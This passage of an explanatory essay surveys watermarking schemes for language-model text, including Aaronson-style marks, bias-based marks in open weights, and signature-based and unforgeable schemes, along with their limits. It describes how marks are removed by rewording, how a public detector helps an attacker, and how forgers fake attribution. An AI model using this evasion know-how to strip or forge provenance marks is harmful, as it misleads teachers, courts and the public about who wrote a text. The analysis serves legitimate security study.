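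Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve, because better models will be better judges. They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has *N* good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that about one in *N* texts satisfies. Only about one acceptable answer then remains, so the model has no freedom to embed a watermark. But if *N* is 2<sup>100</sup>, a model that had to find this answer by trial and error would need around 2<sup>100</sup> drafts, so the argument is weak evidence of what attackers can do in practice.

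### What a removable mark is good for

People can remove today's text watermarks by translating the text or having another model reword it. Aaronson calls this the central technical drawback of schemes like his and says removal takes only a little extra work. He sees promise in watermarks that act on a text's underlying concepts instead of its tokens, but these have no theoretical guarantees.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that, in published research, watermarks like Claude's largely survive light editing but not thorough rewording. They note that this contradicts complaints from some of Claude's users in August 2026 that its watermark was trivial to remove, and from others that it was impossible to escape. A program advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it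 worked.

Even Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are useful. A company can use them to keep its model's output out of the training data for its next model. They also make cheating and misinformation less convenient. Aaronson and Zvi Mowshowitz both expect watermarking to do more good than harm despite its weakness.

The case for watermarking is strongest where few people try to remove the mark. A company that filters web pages for training will mostly see text that nobody has disguised, and missing a few pages does little harm. Watermarking is less useful to a teacher, because the students who most want to hide their use of AI can do so, and a missing mark is not evidence that a person wrote the essay. For disinformation, Zhang and colleagues note that where a claim came from often matters more than whether AI wrote it.

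Some people who don't try to remove the mark wrote the text themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with marked documents. The risk is greatest for translation, which involves choices in nearly every sentence. A positive result therefore shows that the model was involved, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft.

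### Marks in published weights

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the watermarking code, so a lasting mark has to be in the weights.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing the watermark in the biases of the model's last layer. A bias is a number that the model adds to a token's score in every context. The developer adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each token's bias and keeps these numbers as the key. The model then uses some words slightly more often and others slightly less.

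Someone with the key can detect the mark in the weights by comparing the biases with the originals. They can also detect it in about 300 tokens of text by adding up the secret numbers for each distinct token in it. In unrelated text, the positive and negative numbers tend to cancel out, but marked text contains more tokens with positive numbers.

The security proof concerns an attacker who has the marked biases but does not know the originals. To this attacker, the original biases are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones. Removing the mark means moving the biases in one particular direction, and a change made without knowing that direction mostly goes in other directions.

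If the vocabulary has *n* tokens and ε is the typical size of a secret number, adding the mark moves the list of biases by about ε√*n*. Removing it blindly requires moving them by at least about ε*n*/√(log *n*). For 100,277 tokens, the attacker has to move the biases nearly 80 times as far as the developer did, if we ignore constants. The proof counts a model as low quality once its biases are that far from the originals.

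Experiments with two older open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, support the result. The strongest attack tested reduced the detection rate to 50% only by damaging the model until its quality score was 0 out of 100.

The mark is unremovable only for an attacker with this limited knowledge. An attacker could restore the original biases exactly if the developer had once released an unmarked version, or if the attacker knew that the original biases were all zero. The proof for detection from text also covers only attackers who change the biases and leave the rest of the network alone. Christ, Gunn and colleagues argue informally that other changes would not help much, but they leave a proof to future work. People who adapt open models usually change many other weights as well.

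The scheme also loses undetectability, because it changes the model's probabilities. It protects the mark in the model but not in any particular text, so a user can still remove the mark from the output by having another model reword it.

### Faking a mark

Soundness does not stop someone from editing marked text into something the model never wrote. Bai (2025) points out in *Let Watermarks Speak* that robustness makes this easier. If a detector still finds the mark after a few words have changed, a forger can make a harmless answer offensive by changing only a few words, and the detector will still attribute it to the model.

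A forger may not even have to edit the answer. In Bai's example, a model gives sensible answers to a question about cooking a steak and another about what to do when a pet has died. Someone then presents the steak recipe as the reply to the question about the pet. The watermark is genuine, so the detector confirms that the model wrote the text, and the provider cannot show that the prompt is false.

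Bai's remedy is to compute a hash of the prompt, a short string that changes unpredictably if the prompt changes, and embed its bits in the answer as a robust watermark. The program also embeds hashes of earlier parts of the answer in later parts. If someone alters the text or supplies a false prompt, the detector still finds the watermark, but the hash no longer matches. The check requires the secret key, so the public would have to trust whoever runs it.

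### Who can run the detector

Schemes like Aaronson's use the same key to write and detect the mark. If an operator published the key, anyone could write marked text by choosing words the key favours, or see which words to change to remove a mark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues warn in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that attackers could also publish so much marked human writing that nobody would trust the detector.

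Keeping the key secret causes different problems, because people must rely on the company that holds it to check for the watermark. A patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the records to an AI company. If a court needs to know whether a company's model wrote a harmful text, the company is a poor choice to run the check because it has a stake in the result.

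Operators can let the public submit texts to a detector without revealing the key, but every answer helps someone who is trying to remove the mark. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attacker who makes random changes has difficulty knowing when to stop, and could use a public detector to find out. A score would help the attacker more than a yes-or-no answer. Nemecek and colleagues nevertheless want providers to report scores, because outsiders need them to test claims about robustness.

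In October 2026, OpenAI chose to restrict access to its detector, and it was still unsettled whether detection could be open to everyone. Aaronson had understood in August that anyone would be able to check for Claude's watermark, but Anthropic promises only to expand access over time.

By August, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, which commits them to providing detection systems. If each system detects only its own provider's mark, a teacher checking a text would have to try them one after another. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for detectors that work together.

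A provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matches. No public detector can show whether a provider does this. Anthropic says that its mark contains no identifying information, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without an audit of how it assigns keys.

### Putting a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues avoid sharing a secret by using a digital signature, which the operator makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. Their program works as follows:

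1. The model writes a short opening in the usual way.
2. The program signs a hash of the opening, adds error correction, and masks the result so that its bits look random.
3. For each group of one or two bits, the program draws the next short block of text repeatedly until a hash of the block matches. This is the rejection sampling that Hopper and colleagues used for hidden messages.

The detector tries every possible starting point in a text, reads the bits from the blocks and checks the signature. It doesn't need the model or any secret.

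Some blocks are so predictable that every draw gives the same words. If the hash of these words doesn't match, the program eventually accepts the closest block it has found, which leaves an error in the signature. The detector can repair a limited number of these errors, at most two in the experiments, so a text with many predictable passages could fail detection.

A signature also takes up a lot of text. With blocks of 16 or 32 characters, each signature required about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The proof that the text looks unmarked to people without the public key requires much longer blocks. If each token contributes 1 bit of min-entropy and each block needs 128 bits, a 360-bit signature with one bit per block takes about 46,000 tokens. Bai objects that it is unrealistic to assume every block of a language model's output has a minimum amount of entropy.

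The scheme is only weakly robust. Each block's hash also depends on all the blocks before it, so changing one word can scramble every later bit of the signature. Detection is guaranteed only if an unbroken stretch twice the length of a complete signed unit survives. At the tested settings, that is about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

The protection against forgery is also limited. The proof guarantees only that a text with a valid mark has at least one stretch in common with genuine output. That stretch is the length of the signed opening, which was just 16 or 32 characters in the experiments. The signature does not cover the words after the opening, so it cannot prove that the model wrote them. A longer opening would strengthen the guarantee but make the mark even more fragile.

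### Signatures that tolerate edits

An ordinary digital signature becomes invalid if anyone changes a single letter of the signed text, so a watermark that worked the same way would be fragile. A robust watermark has to accept texts that differ slightly from what the model wrote. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* resolves this conflict by counting a text as forged only if it is far from everything the attacker has seen the model write. The detector should accept a text if it is close to part of a genuine answer, and reject it otherwise.

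The construction uses a hash that is much shorter than the text but still reveals whether two texts are close. The operator signs this hash with an ordinary digital signature and hides the result in the model's output. When someone submits an edited text, the detector recovers the signed hash and checks whether the text is close enough to the original. An efficient attacker cannot make the detector accept a distant text, even with the public detection key and many watermarked answers.

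Unforgeability also protects honest users better than soundness does. If someone reads a model's answer and then writes a very different text, soundness does not cover that text because it is no longer independent of the key. Unforgeability ensures that the text has only a negligible probability of triggering the detector.

Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" can reverse a text's meaning while leaving it close to the original. The paper therefore adds a procedure that recovers the original wording of copied passages. A provider accused over an offensive text could show what its model had written, and a teacher could compare a student's essay with the AI-written source before deciding whether the student had broken the rules. However, recovery does not expose a false prompt, because the steak recipe would still match a genuine answer perfectly.

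The scheme is robust, unforgeable and undetectable to anyone without the keys, but the theorem guarantees this only for substitutions. It does not cover added or deleted words, which are common when people edit prose.
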